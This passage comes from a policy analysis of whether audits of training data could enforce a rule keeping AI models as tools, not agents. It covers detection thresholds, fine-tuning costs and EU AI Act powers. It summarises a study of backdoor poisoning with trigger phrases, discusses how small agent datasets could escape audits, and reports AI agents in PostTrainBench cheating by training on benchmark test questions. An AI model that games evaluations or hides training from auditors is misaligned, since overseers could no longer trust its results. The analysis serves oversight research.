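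Liu and colleagues limited the losses by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the environments. After practice in a version of WebShop with such details, the model scored 25.8 per cent on chores, compared with 17.0 after the ordinary version and 21.9 before any practice. Irrelevant records had a similar benefit in the SynthAPI experiments. When the team turned off reasoning before each action during training in ALFWorld, the model did as well or nearly as well on chores as it did with reasoning, but its shopping score fell to 1 per cent.

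Larger models trained on software have done better outside that field. Raoof and colleagues tested the Together AI and SkyRL models on six other benchmarks covering terminal work, code editing, function calling, medical records, general research and finance. The two models averaged 24.1 and 24.8 per cent, while the original Qwen3-32B averaged 21.8. These averages are calculated from the paper's individual scores, each of which is the model's best result across the scaffolds tried.

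The gains were small and uneven. Together AI's model improved from 68.3 to 77.2 per cent on function calling but fell from 7.5 to 4.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The SkyRL model more than doubled its Terminal-Bench score, to 16.2, but lost 11.6 points on code editing. The 32-billion-parameter model that Raoof and colleagues trained on 100,000 varied demonstrations averaged 43.3 on the same six tests. On this evidence, practising one kind of work does not produce a general agent. A developer who relied on practice would probably need environments for many kinds of work, and those take time and money to build.

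### What an inspector would find in the files

The next table lists what each developer would have had in storage before training and what the training produced. The trajectory counts are estimates. Together AI's model made 512 attempts in each of 200 steps, and RepoNavigator made eight attempts at each of about 4,000 issues.

| Project | Stored before training | Produced during training |
|---|---|---|
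| Yang and colleagues, preparation only | Issues, code changes, single-turn answers and about 10 billion tokens of simulated agent sessions | Single-turn edits and tests |
| Raoof and colleagues, best 8B model | 10,000 demonstrations and about 5,000 puzzles with tests | Further trajectories |
| Together AI | 4,500 software tasks with tests | About 102,000 trajectories |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 4,000 issues with lists of functions | About 32,000 trajectories for each model |

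An inspector searching the training data for trajectories would easily find the simulated sessions behind Kimi-Dev, because they run to billions of tokens and follow a regular format, with special tags around every tool call. Without these sessions, the inspector would find only material that a company building a programming assistant would want anyway.

Some of that material is close to agent data. The mid-training set for Kimi-Dev also contained 20 billion tokens of human developers' code changes in their original order, each with the developer's note. Yang and colleagues point out that this sequence closely resembles an agent's alternation of reasoning and action. It isn't a trajectory by the usual definition because it includes no responses from an environment, but the team easily turned some of it into simulated sessions. Others training a model could do the same after inspecting their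 data.

With reinforcement learning, an inspector could find no trajectories in the training data even though the model went on to learn from 100,000 of them, about 20 times as many as *SWE-smith* used. The inspector would see the tasks and tests but could not tell from them what kind of training they were for. For example, Yang and colleagues list R2E-Gym among the sources for Kimi-Dev's single-turn practice, and Together AI used the same collection to train an agent. RepoNavigator's files would show even less sign of agent training, because an issue paired with a list of functions is an ordinary question with an answer.

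The difference is that, to train an agent, the training program has to run the model on the tasks in a scaffold. Together AI's program ran 512 isolated copies of software projects at a time to do this, and the load from these and other experiments at first crashed the system that managed the copies. An inspector could find signs of such a run in the training code, the computing logs and any trajectories the developer kept, but not in the dataset that existed before training.

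## What amount of agent data must an audit be able to detect?

An audit must be able to detect the smallest amount of agent data that would take a model over the capability line. If the model starts a little below the line, that amount may be a hundred trajectories or fewer, which is less than 0.01 per cent of a large fine-tuning stage. A model that starts above the line needs no agent data, so the audit would have none to detect. No published work appears to give this minimum, so the derivation and arithmetic below are original and take only their inputs from published experiments.

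### The smallest dataset that crosses the line

Let m be the starting model, with everything it has learned before the developer adds the trajectories that the audit is looking for. Let P(N, m) be the score it reaches on an agent benchmark after training on N good trajectories, and let c be the capability line on the same benchmark. The amount that the audit must be able to detect is then

D(m, c) = the smallest N for which P(N, m) ≥ c

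An audit must reliably detect amounts of agent data as small as D, the smallest amount that is enough to give a model agentic skill. If 300 trajectories are enough but the audit reliably detects only 1,000 or more, a developer can train on 300 and pass.

If P(0, m) is at or above c, then D is zero and no audit of the data can enforce the rule. A regulator should therefore measure P(0, m) first. It could do this with Qin and colleagues' method of running base models as agents, which they recommend to developers as a diagnostic during pretraining.

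The formula specifies good trajectories because a model can learn very different amounts from datasets of equal size, as Raoof and colleagues found with 95 datasets. An auditor must assume the developer will use the best N trajectories it can get.

This means published experiments can only put an upper limit on D. If 100 trajectories take a model over the threshold in an experiment, D is at most 100. If they don't, D could still be 100 or less, because a better set of 100 might have worked. The upper limit falls whenever someone finds a recipe that needs fewer trajectories.

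The score may also dip as trajectories are added. Yang and colleagues trained one Kimi-Dev checkpoint on another model's reasoning, and with 200 trajectories it scored well below the general trend, perhaps because it had memorised one narrow way of working. A regulator who tested only that size would overestimate D.

### How the amount falls as starting models improve

Suppose a model's score stays at P(0, m) until it has trained on n₀ trajectories, and then rises by b points with each doubling. For a model that starts below the line,

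D = n₀ × 2^((c − P(0, m)) / b)

D grows exponentially with the distance to the line, so a modest improvement in the starting model reduces D a great deal. If each doubling of the data adds 2 points, each extra 2 points of starting score halves D. The table assumes that rate, a capability line of 20 per cent and n₀ = 12, which roughly fits the 7-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues trained on unchecked trajectories in *SWE-Dev*.

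| Starting score | Doublings needed | Trajectories needed (D) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9 | 6,144 |
| 10% | 5 | 384 |
| 18% | 1 | 24 |
| 20% or more | – | 0 |

Models learn at different rates. Pan and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model started at 7.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, so the formula gives about 1,100 trajectories, but training on 491 raised its score to 20.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues' own model also needed far fewer trajectories when trained only on successful ones.

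The measured results still show the same steep fall in D. With the line at 20 per cent, D is at most 2,300 for Wang and colleagues' model and at most 491 for Pan and colleagues'. It is zero for Qwen3-32B, which scored 23 per cent before Together AI trained it. The teams used different scaffolds and trajectories, so the exact ratios between these values mean little.

Kimi-Dev is a cleaner comparison because Yang and colleagues fine-tuned every version on trajectories from the same collection. With the line set at roughly 39 per cent, preparing the model cut D from 5,016 trajectories to 100.

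That preparation included billions of tokens of simulated agent sessions, so the amount an audit must be able to detect depends on which training stages it covers. An audit of the whole training history could look for those sessions, but an audit of only the last stage would have to find the hundred trajectories. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded open-weight model may have records of only that last stage, since the original developer may never have published records of the earlier ones.

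Nobody seems to have measured D for any line above the starting score in a model known to have had no agent training, such as the checkpoint Qin and colleagues trained without trajectories.

### The same trajectories as a share of training

Regulators may prefer to write a limit as a percentage, so the table converts three small datasets into shares of three amounts of training data. At NVIDIA, Singhal and colleagues used the first two amounts, 100 billion tokens for fine-tuning and 500 billion for mid-training. The third is an assumed corpus of 15 trillion tokens, towards the upper end of the 200 billion to 20 trillion that *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives as typical.

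| Agent data | 100-billion-token fine-tuning stage | 500-billion-token mid-training stage | 15-trillion-token corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million tokens (78 trajectories, Xiao and colleagues) | 0.0033% | 0.00066% | 0.000022% |
| 8.4 million tokens (100 trajectories, Yang and colleagues) | 0.0084% | 0.0017% | 0.000056% |
| 403 million tokens (5,016 trajectories, Yang and colleagues) | 0.40% | 0.081% | 0.0027% |

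An auditor would have to find one token in 12,000 to detect the hundred trajectories in the fine-tuning stage, and one in 4.5 million to detect the 78 in the full corpus. The lower two rows probably include repeated passes over the same data, so the files themselves may be even smaller.

Developers who mix agent data into a larger training stage often make it 10 to 20 per cent of the mixture. That is 3,000 to 6,000 times the smallest figure in the first column, so an audit designed around normal practice could miss a much smaller dataset that is still sufficient. Normal practice is also moving further from the minimum. Singhal and colleagues have since expanded their collection of trajectories from 39 billion tokens to about 90 billion, which is 27,000 times as many as the 78 trajectories contain, because more agent data still helps their models. A much smaller amount could still be enough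 for a model to reach a low threshold of skill.

### Does the count matter, or the share?

Both teams used their small datasets alone, as the last stage of training, so the percentages in the table do not describe any actual experiment. The same trajectories might teach a model much less if a developer mixed them into 100 billion tokens of other text.

The two arrangements change the weights very differently. Yang and colleagues also tested a single weight update, which used about 2.1 million tokens. If their other updates were the same size, training on the hundred trajectories took about four updates, which contained no other text. A 100-billion-token stage would take about 48,000 updates of that size. About a hundred of them would include a trajectory, which would make up about 4 per cent of the update's text.

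Nobody seems to have compared these two arrangements with agent data. The best evidence that the number of examples can matter more than their share of the data comes from security research. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested how many malicious documents an attacker would need to place in a model's pretraining data.

They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each malicious document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish, and was meant to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. Models of every size learned to do this from 250 such documents, but none did from 100.

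The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. This was 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. The team also found that, in fine-tuning, using a hundred times as many clean examples made little difference to how many malicious ones an attacker needed.

Souly and colleagues also found that concentrating the examples could make them less effective. When they continued training an existing model with more malicious examples in each batch, the model had to see more of them in total before it learned the behaviour. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates that include the examples. If agent data worked the same way, a hundred trajectories spread over a hundred updates might teach a model more than the same hundred packed into four.

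But to respond to a trigger phrase, a model only has to learn a single link between the phrase and a kind of output that takes no competence to produce. Ordinary text presumably never contains the phrase, so no amount of it contradicts the link. An agent, by contrast, has to choose different actions in thousands of situations and interpret results it has never seen before. Ordinary text may also teach it competing habits, since a question on a web page is usually followed by an answer and not a tool call. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. Their result is a reason to doubt limits set as a percentage of training data, but their figure of 250 documents is not an estimate of how many trajectories a model needs to become an agent.

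There is also evidence that the share can be decisive. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on a mixture of invented biographies and web text, then counted how many biographical facts they could recall. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 320,000 biographies, recalled almost nothing when the biographies made up 25 per cent or less of the mixture. Its recall began to climb steadily above 30 per cent. A larger model, trained on four times as many biographies, recalled almost nothing when they made up 30 per cent of the mixture, but about 80 per cent of the facts when they made up 40 per cent.

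With the share at 20 per cent, the smaller model's recall stayed close to zero even when the team trained it on 16 times as much text, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. The team found a similar jump when they taught models to calculate the slope of a line between two points, so the effect is not confined to memorised facts.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues explain that a model has limited capacity and uses it where it reduces prediction errors most. If a fact comes up too rarely in the mixture, the model does better overall by using that capacity for web text. Larger models have more capacity, and the critical share falls as models grow. The researchers also got a model to remember more by training it on a random subset of the biographies at the same share of the mixture, since each remaining biography then came up more often.

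These two studies can be reconciled by looking at how much the models had to learn. The poisoned models had to learn one simple rule, while the models in the biography experiment had to store more than a million unrelated facts. Agentic skill probably falls between the two. A model that already has most of the skill may need to learn little more than how to use it, which would take up little capacity. A small model with almost no agentic skill would have much more to learn, and diluting the trajectories could make them useless.

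The safest audit would measure agent data separately for each training stage and record the order of the stages. For each stage, it should list the number of different trajectories, how many times the model trained on each, and what other data was included. A developer's last 8.4 million tokens would then appear as a stage made up entirely of agent data, rather than as a tiny fraction of a 15-trillion-token corpus.

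The order matters because later training can weaken what a model learned earlier. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, the malicious behaviour gradually faded, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the examples. Developers also have reasons to put their best agent data last. Singhal and colleagues reserve their highest-quality trajectories for fine-tuning and use the rest, including some from older teacher models, in mid-training. A hundred trajectories from the last stage may therefore be better than a hundred from an earlier stage, and their effect less weakened by later training.

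### Finding 78 trajectories among a million examples

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a million examples, 78 of which are trajectories, and makes no attempt to disguise them. An inspector reads n examples chosen at random. The chance of missing every trajectory is approximately

(1 − n / 1,000,000)^78

For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one trajectory, the sample size n has to be about 38,000. Reviewing that many examples at a minute each would take more than 600 hours, and the sample would contain three trajectories on average. The next table gives the sample size needed for other amounts of agent data.

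| Trajectories in a million examples | Random sample for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|
| 78 | About 38,000 |
| 100 | About 30,000 |
| 5,016 | About 600 |
| 100,000 (10 per cent) | 29 |

An inspector could catch a developer who used the usual share of agent data with an afternoon's reading. But to detect 78 trajectories, the inspector would have to read 3.8 per cent of the dataset, however large it is. In a corpus of 15 billion web documents, that is more than 560 million documents.

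Sampling by length would make the trajectories much easier to find. The 78 trajectories average 42,400 tokens, so if the other examples average 500, a trajectory is about 85 times as long as an ordinary example. An inspector who picks random positions in the text and reads whichever example is there would need only about 460 picks for the same 95 per cent chance. Sorting the examples by length might work even better, unless the dataset also contained many long documents.

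The inspector could instead run a classifier over the whole dataset. If it wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the examples that aren't agent trajectories, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms in a million examples. Even if it finds all 78 trajectories, only about one flagged example in 14 will be a trajectory. Still, a person could read everything it flagged in about 18 hours. If the classifier missed half of the trajectories, the 39 it found would still be enough to show that the developer had used agent data.

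Developers already check for some of the features that a classifier would look for. Before training on agent data, *ZGCM-1* converted it to a common format, made sure that every tool call had a matching result and a unique identifier, and discarded examples that could not be repaired. It reports that mismatched formats made the resulting agents substantially worse. An inspector could run the same checks to find agent trajectories. These checks would work less well on a web crawl, where transcripts come in many formats and software manuals are full of sample tool calls.

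At the same error rate, the classifier would also raise 15 million false alarms in a pretraining corpus of 15 billion documents. An ordinary audit can therefore check a small, separate fine-tuning set, but auditing a pretraining corpus would require either a far more accurate classifier or a limit high enough that missing a few hundred trajectories would not matter.

### Why a limit of zero does not work

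Excluding every trajectory is the obvious response if a hundred can be too many, but it is difficult because people now publish many agent recordings alongside their code.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched GitHub for files produced by SpecStory, a program that saves a developer's sessions with a coding agent as text. By the end of April 2026, they had found 14,789 sessions in 1,441 public repositories. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) uses sessions logged by a different program, Entire.io. By September 2026, it had almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories, with 2 million tool calls in total, or about 110 per session. Many of the records include the tools' results, and more than 6,600 include the agent's reasoning.

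These recordings come from only two logging programs, but each collection has more than 180 times as many trajectories as Xiao and colleagues used. A crawler might not collect all of them. Entire.io, for example, keeps its logs on a separate branch of each repository, so a crawler that copies only the main branch would miss them. Many of the SpecStory sessions are probably short, since most come from groups whose median session has three user messages.

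A corpus can contain thousands of these sessions and still have a tiny share of agent data. If the 14,789 SpecStory sessions were as long as LIMI's trajectories, they would total about 630 million tokens. That would be 0.004 per cent of a 15-trillion-token corpus, but more than 1.5 times the 403 million tokens that Yang and colleagues used in their largest fine-tuning run.

If the limit were zero, almost every developer that trained on public code would therefore break the rule, including those building only tools. An inspector also could not confirm that a developer had complied, because to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single trajectory by random sampling, the inspector would have to read 95 per cent of the dataset.

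A workable limit has to be below D but above the number of trajectories that remain after a developer has made a reasonable effort to remove them. If D is 78, a developer who had crawled all 14,789 SpecStory sessions would have to remove more than 99.4 per cent of them. That is feasible for this collection because SpecStory saves its files in a folder with a standard name. Transcripts pasted into blog posts or bug reports are harder to find because they have no such label.

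Filtering by document can miss this kind of material. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from training data, either as whole documents or token by token, to keep the models from learning medicine. Their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the computation when they removed documents, and with less than 1/7,000 when they removed tokens. Medical passages often appear in documents about something else, so removing whole documents either leaves those passages in or discards a lot of harmless text with them.

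Rathi and Radford also recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from English web pages that happened to quote a few French phrases. Learning to act as an agent from similar fragments of agent data is presumably harder, and nobody has shown that a model can do it. But the example shows why a developer who has removed every document labelled as agent data cannot assume that the model has learned no agentic skill from the rest.

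Developers do not always know what is in their own training data either. The system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that an early version of the model sometimes referred to a fictional company from one of Anthropic's own experiments on deceptive behaviour. Anthropic traced this to about 150,000 transcripts that the researchers had published, which had ended up in the pretraining data. The transcripts were not agent trajectories, but they were numerous and had a distinctive format, and it was the model's odd behaviour that led Anthropic to them.

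Anthropic responded by adding machine-readable markers to the transcripts it publishes, so that developers can exclude those transcripts from future training data. If the makers of coding agents and logging programs did the same, developers could remove most new recordings with a simple text search. This would not help them remove recordings that are already online.

A regulator could instead set a different limit for each stage of training. Developers assemble fine-tuning data deliberately, from sources they can list, so a limit close to zero is reasonable for that stage. An audit could plausibly find a hundred trajectories in a set of a million examples. For pretraining on web text, the limit would have to allow for thousands of stray transcripts. That would be safe only if trajectories scattered through early training teach a model far less than the same number at the end.

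## Would detecting that amount make a tools-only rule effective?

Even an audit that could reliably find a hundred trajectories at any stage of a developer's training would cover only that developer's training. Anyone who can fine-tune the model after release could add a hundred trajectories for about $12 of computing, and a developer who uses reinforcement learning needs no stored trajectories. A limit on agent data could make high levels of skill harder to reach unnoticed, but an effective tools-only rule would also have to limit something else, such as measured skill, computing time or what deployed models may do.

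### The price of adding trajectories after release

Training a model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. Yang and colleagues trained their 72-billion-parameter Kimi-Dev model on a hundred trajectories, or 8.4 million tokens, which comes to

6 × 72 billion × 8.4 million ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations

An H100, a common data-centre GPU, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, the hundred trajectories would take about 2.5 hours of GPU time and the full set of 5,016 about 121 hours. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent of an H100 at $2.50 to $3 an hour. At the higher price, the two runs would cost about $8 and $360. The formula leaves out some of the computation for long texts, which could add 50 per cent or more to these figures.

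A customer who doesn't want to manage GPUs can pay by the token to use Tinker, Thinking Machines' fine-tuning service, which is open to everyone. The table applies Tinker's January 2026 prices to the token counts from the Kimi-Dev experiment. The prices come from a copy on SkillsMP, a directory of add-ons for AI agents.

| Model | Price per million tokens | 100 trajectories | 5,016 trajectories |
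|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | $0.40 | $3.36 | $161 |
| Qwen3-32B | $1.47 | $12.35 | $592 |
| Qwen3-235B | $2.04 | $17.14 | $822 |

Huynh (2026) reports in *Tinker Model Pricing* that Tinker's price for the smallest model was due to rise by 10% in July. Huynh also estimates that, for small models, Tinker costs two to four times as much as renting GPUs directly.

These sums cover the training but not the cost of making the trajectories, which anyone can avoid by downloading published ones. Spending this much doesn't guarantee the same result, because a model whose developer had obeyed a tools-only rule would lack Kimi-Dev's preparation on simulated agent sessions and would probably gain less.

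If the developer releases the model's weights, nobody needs permission to do this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that people can fine-tune open-weight models for harmful purposes without oversight. Developers cannot recall downloaded copies, so a regulator who later found the model too easy to turn into an agent could do little about it.

Keeping the weights private helps only if the developer also refuses to fine-tune the model for customers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which ten examples, submitted through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. OpenAI is now closing that service, which no longer accepts new users, according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*. Existing customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027, according to a company email quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve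 fine-tuning availability*. In April 2026, however, Microsoft (2026) was expanding its own fine-tuning of OpenAI's o4-mini, which it describes as popular for agentic work.

A fine-tuning service may be the best place to audit agent data. The provider receives the customer's file before training, and a hundred trajectories uploaded on their own would be easy to recognise. Reinforcement fine-tuning is harder to screen because the customer supplies tasks and a program that grades the answers, not trajectories.

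### What an AI agent can do with one GPU and ten hours

Fine-tuning also takes less expertise than it used to, because AI agents can do much of the work. Rank and colleagues gave agents a base model, a benchmark to improve on, internet access and ten hours on one H100. The agents had to find or write the training data and build the training program. The test used four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters each, and seven benchmarks on subjects such as mathematics, programming and health advice.

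The largest gains were in function calling, which the team measured with a part of BFCL that requires a single correct call. The four base models averaged 1.5 per cent, or 1.7 per cent with a few examples in the prompt. After training by Claude Opus 4.6, the most successful agent, they averaged 75.9 per cent, compared with 85.0 per cent for the official instruction-following versions. An agent beat the official version by 89 per cent to 67 with Gemma-3-4B and by 91 to 84 with SmolLM3-3B. Renting the GPU costs up to about $30 per attempt. Using Claude Opus 4.6 seems to add about $25, if the quoted fee of $600 to $750 covers all 28 combinations of model and benchmark.

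Some of the agents cheated. The public BFCL dataset has a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which trained the Gemma model to 89 per cent, repeatedly used this section for training with other base models or in other runs. Claude Opus 4.6 copied two BFCL questions into a training script and labelled them as exact copies. Rank and colleagues used another AI model to look for cheating and replaced the score of any run it flagged with the base model's score, so the 89 per cent presumably passed this check. They acknowledge that the check can miss cheating.

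Even a score earned honestly on this test would fall well short of demonstrating agentic skill, and none of the seven benchmarks requires the model to complete a multi-step task with tools. Broad improvement was also much harder. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 23.2 per cent across the seven benchmarks, with harder ones weighted more heavily, while the official models averaged 51.1 per cent. The ICML version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9 per cent for the best agent, and newer agents would probably do better.

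*PostTrainBench* therefore shows that someone with little knowledge of machine learning can buy a narrow improvement for less than $100. To find out whether they could also buy agentic skill, a team could repeat the experiment with a multi-step benchmark and base models known not to have been trained on agent trajectories.

### Is it still worth limiting the data?

Nobody seems to have published a direct argument for or against limiting agent data in particular, so the arguments on both sides have to come from the experiments and from work on related rules.

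One argument for a limit is that models learning by imitation seem to need many trajectories to become highly skilled. Of the five teams compared earlier, only one passed 50 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, and it used more than 12,000 trajectories. If regulators set the capability line at 50 per cent, an audit of a similar model would have to detect thousands of trajectories, and a random sample of a few hundred examples from a million would probably be enough. No published work defends this argument.

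*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case about dangerous knowledge, arguing that filtering it out of pretraining data can give open-weight models safeguards that resist tampering. It quotes an earlier study by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over what a model can already do, and that a little more fine-tuning can revive a hidden ability. If agentic skill works the same way, it would be better to keep a model from learning it than to suppress it later.

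Agentic skill is probably harder to filter out than dangerous facts, though. Some of it comes from ordinary text, code and instructions, as Qin and colleagues showed with their staged model, and a developer of tools would want to keep that data.

A data limit might also make agents more expensive to build. Fu and colleagues spent about $113 on each of their trajectories, and a developer who couldn't buy or download any would have to secretly spend a similar amount on each one. But the limit would raise the cost only while trajectories are scarce, and people already publish thousands of them. No one seems to have advocated this argument in print either.

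The argument that violations can be proved has more support. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says that an agreement on AI may be politically possible only if states can tell whether the others are complying. A trajectory in a fine-tuning file is clear evidence of a violation. A benchmark score is weaker evidence because it can change by ten points with the scaffold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes rules on training data among those that states could eventually verify, at least for models trained on thousands of chips over several months.

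The same paper excludes violations as small as a hundred trajectories. Its methods could verify a rule that applied to 90 per cent of a model's training data, but not necessarily one that applied to all of it, because a developer could break the second rule with little computing. It also warns that random sampling may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise. Whistleblowers could expose a large project, but they are less useful when few people know about the violation, and one person could fine-tune a model on a hundred trajectories. So although finding agent data would prove a breach, a developer could have broken the rule even if none were found.

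Better starting models also weaken a data limit, because they need fewer trajectories. Xiao and colleagues make the strongest claim, that a few well-chosen demonstrations are enough to make a model autonomous, but the model they used was already an agent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) names progress in algorithms as a main difficulty in verifying agreements, including those that limit computing. Regulators would similarly have to keep tightening a limit on data, perhaps until nobody who trained on web text could meet it.

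A developer can also train an agent without stored trajectories. Together AI's reinforcement learning matched what *SWE-smith* achieved with about 5,000 trajectories, which supports the idea that practice can replace demonstrations. Branwen and the *If Anyone Builds It* site expect, more broadly, that pursuing more effective tools will produce agents, though neither discusses data audits.

If a data limit pushed developers from imitation to practice, they would need well over a hundred times as much computing to reach a similar score. Together AI's practice run used 64 GPUs for six days, or 9,216 GPU-hours, which would cost $23,000 to $28,000 at the H100 prices above. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate 403 million tokens of data would take about 54 GPU-hours. Most AI companies could afford the extra computing, but would find it harder to hide. This may be the best reason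 to keep a data limit as part of a wider rule, even though it would not stop a determined developer.

### What else a rule could limit

Instead of limiting data, regulators could limit how well a model performs as an agent, how developers let it practise, or what it may do once deployed. The table compares all four options.

| What the rule limits | Evidence an inspector needs | How it improves on a data limit | What it could miss |
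|---|---|---|---|
| Measured agentic skill | The model, a good scaffold and suitable tests | Covers skill from any source | Skill that the tests fail to bring out |
| Reinforcement learning environments and computing time | Training code, computing logs and records of chips | Covers practice without stored trajectories | Fine-tuning on small datasets |
| Scaffolds and permissions | Records of deployed models' actions and access | Covers models that were already skilled | Copies that people run privately |

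Testing only the released model would miss what a few dollars of fine-tuning could add. A regulator could fine-tune a copy on several thousand of the best available trajectories and then test it as an agent. Training a 32-billion-parameter model this way would cost about $600 at Tinker's January price. If the copy crossed the capability line, the model would fail something like Aguirre's requirement that a passive system stay passive after modest modification. If the copy stayed below the line, the regulator would have to repeat the test when better trajectories or training methods appeared.

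OpenAI has tested open-weight models in this way for other dangers. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned its gpt-oss model for harmful uses. The model's performance improved, especially in biology, but on average remained below that of OpenAI's o3. The paper also calls for methods that would prevent users from fine-tuning a model for certain tasks. A reliable method of that kind would do more for a tools-only rule than a perfect data audit, because it would still protect the model after release.

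An inspector also has to know that the tested model is the one in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that could run only code both sides had approved. They caution that current chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state and that the science of evaluation is still young. The test result would also depend on the scaffold and the number of attempts allowed.

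A limit on computing would restrict reinforcement learning more effectively than training on small datasets. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the institute's draft treaty, which would require monitoring of training runs above 10²² operations and prohibit post-training above 10²³ and all training above 10²⁴. It would cover computing clusters equivalent to 16 H100s or more. MIRI chose these limits to prevent superintelligence without covering most household and personal use.

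If fine-tuning counted as a separate run, Yang and colleagues' training on a hundred trajectories would use less than a two-thousandth of the computing needed to trigger monitoring, and training on their full set would use less than a fiftieth. If Together AI's 64 GPUs were H100s working at 40 per cent of capacity, its run would use about 1.3 × 10²² operations, just above the monitoring threshold, and the GPUs would exceed the threshold for a cluster. The run would still be far too small for the methods Baker and colleagues describe, which are designed for thousands of chips.

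Lower computing limits could cover more of this training, but would also affect much ordinary research. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes keeping verified logs of training runs and capping the computing available to workloads without them. To stop the run on a hundred trajectories, the cap would have to restrict jobs that use one GPU for less than three hours. Scher and colleagues would add legal bans on dangerous research to their computing limits. These bans would apply regardless of a run's size, but would be harder to verify.

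Limiting the environments would be difficult because developers use the same software tasks to train both tools and agents. A rule would have to restrict how developers use the tasks rather than which tasks they may keep.

A rule on permissions could restrict what a model may do in use, but not how it is trained. For example, it might require a person to approve each payment or each change to a live computer system. This comes closest to Karnofsky's original distinction between displaying an answer and executing it. Banning scaffolds would accomplish little, since programmers can easily write their own, but companies that provide models could restrict which tools they connect to them. Banks and other online services could also refuse requests from unapproved agents, if they could recognise them.

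Baker and colleagues list input filters and output checks among the rules that states could verify for large-scale deployment. Small deployments are harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart point out that a monitor has to know about every running copy of the model, and suggest keeping the weights inside a closely watched data centre, which would rule out releasing them. Combining open weights with a tools-only rule would require models that are hard to train into agents, and none of the experiments here demonstrates such a model.

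### What European law lets an auditor see

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning but does not require the exact mixture. For text, the developer reports one of three size ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Adding 8.4 million tokens of trajectories to a 15-trillion-token corpus would not change the reported range.

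Developers have to name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3 per cent of all the public data of that type they used. For smaller public datasets, a general description is enough. A developer who used 10 trillion tokens of public text would have to name a set of trajectories only if it contained more than 300 billion tokens, and Singhal and colleagues' entire collection has about 90 billion.

For synthetic data, developers say whether they used any and identify the models that produced it. A reader might learn that Claude had written some of the training data, but not whether it had written trajectories or answers to questions. This part of the form covers training on the output of "another AI model", and it is unclear whether that includes the trajectories a model produces during its own reinforcement learning. For data from other sources, developers need to give only a narrative description.

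The form would reveal even less about training added after release. A company that modifies someone else's model has to publish a summary only if the change is enough to make the company the provider of the resulting model. Twelve dollars' worth of fine-tuning seems unlikely to do that. Even if it did, the summary would cover only the data used for the modification and wouldn't have to report the number of trajectories.

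The Commission's AI Office can check whether a developer has completed the form correctly, and the penalty for breaking the rule can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office will not check whether particular works are in the training data. A developer could therefore complete the form honestly without revealing that agent data made up less than 0.01 per cent of the mixture. If the developer had generated the trajectories itself, the form might not reveal a share of 10 per cent either.

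The AI Office's inspection powers go further. *Article 92* of the AI Act allows it to evaluate a model when a developer's information is insufficient to check compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the access it can demand, including source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also appoint independent experts and require the developer to stop logging what the inspectors do. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

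The list does not include training datasets, but it is open-ended, so the Commission could argue that inspectors need the data and that employees already have access to it. A developer could reply that the law grants access to a model, not to the files used to train it. If inspectors did obtain a separate fine-tuning set, they could plausibly find a hundred trajectories in it, but that alone would not establish a violation, because the AI Act does not limit agent data.

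The same powers are much better suited to enforcing a limit on measured skill. Even without finding any stored trajectories, inspectors with the weights could in principle fine-tune a copy of the model and test it as an agent, and with the source code they could look for a scaffold in the training program.
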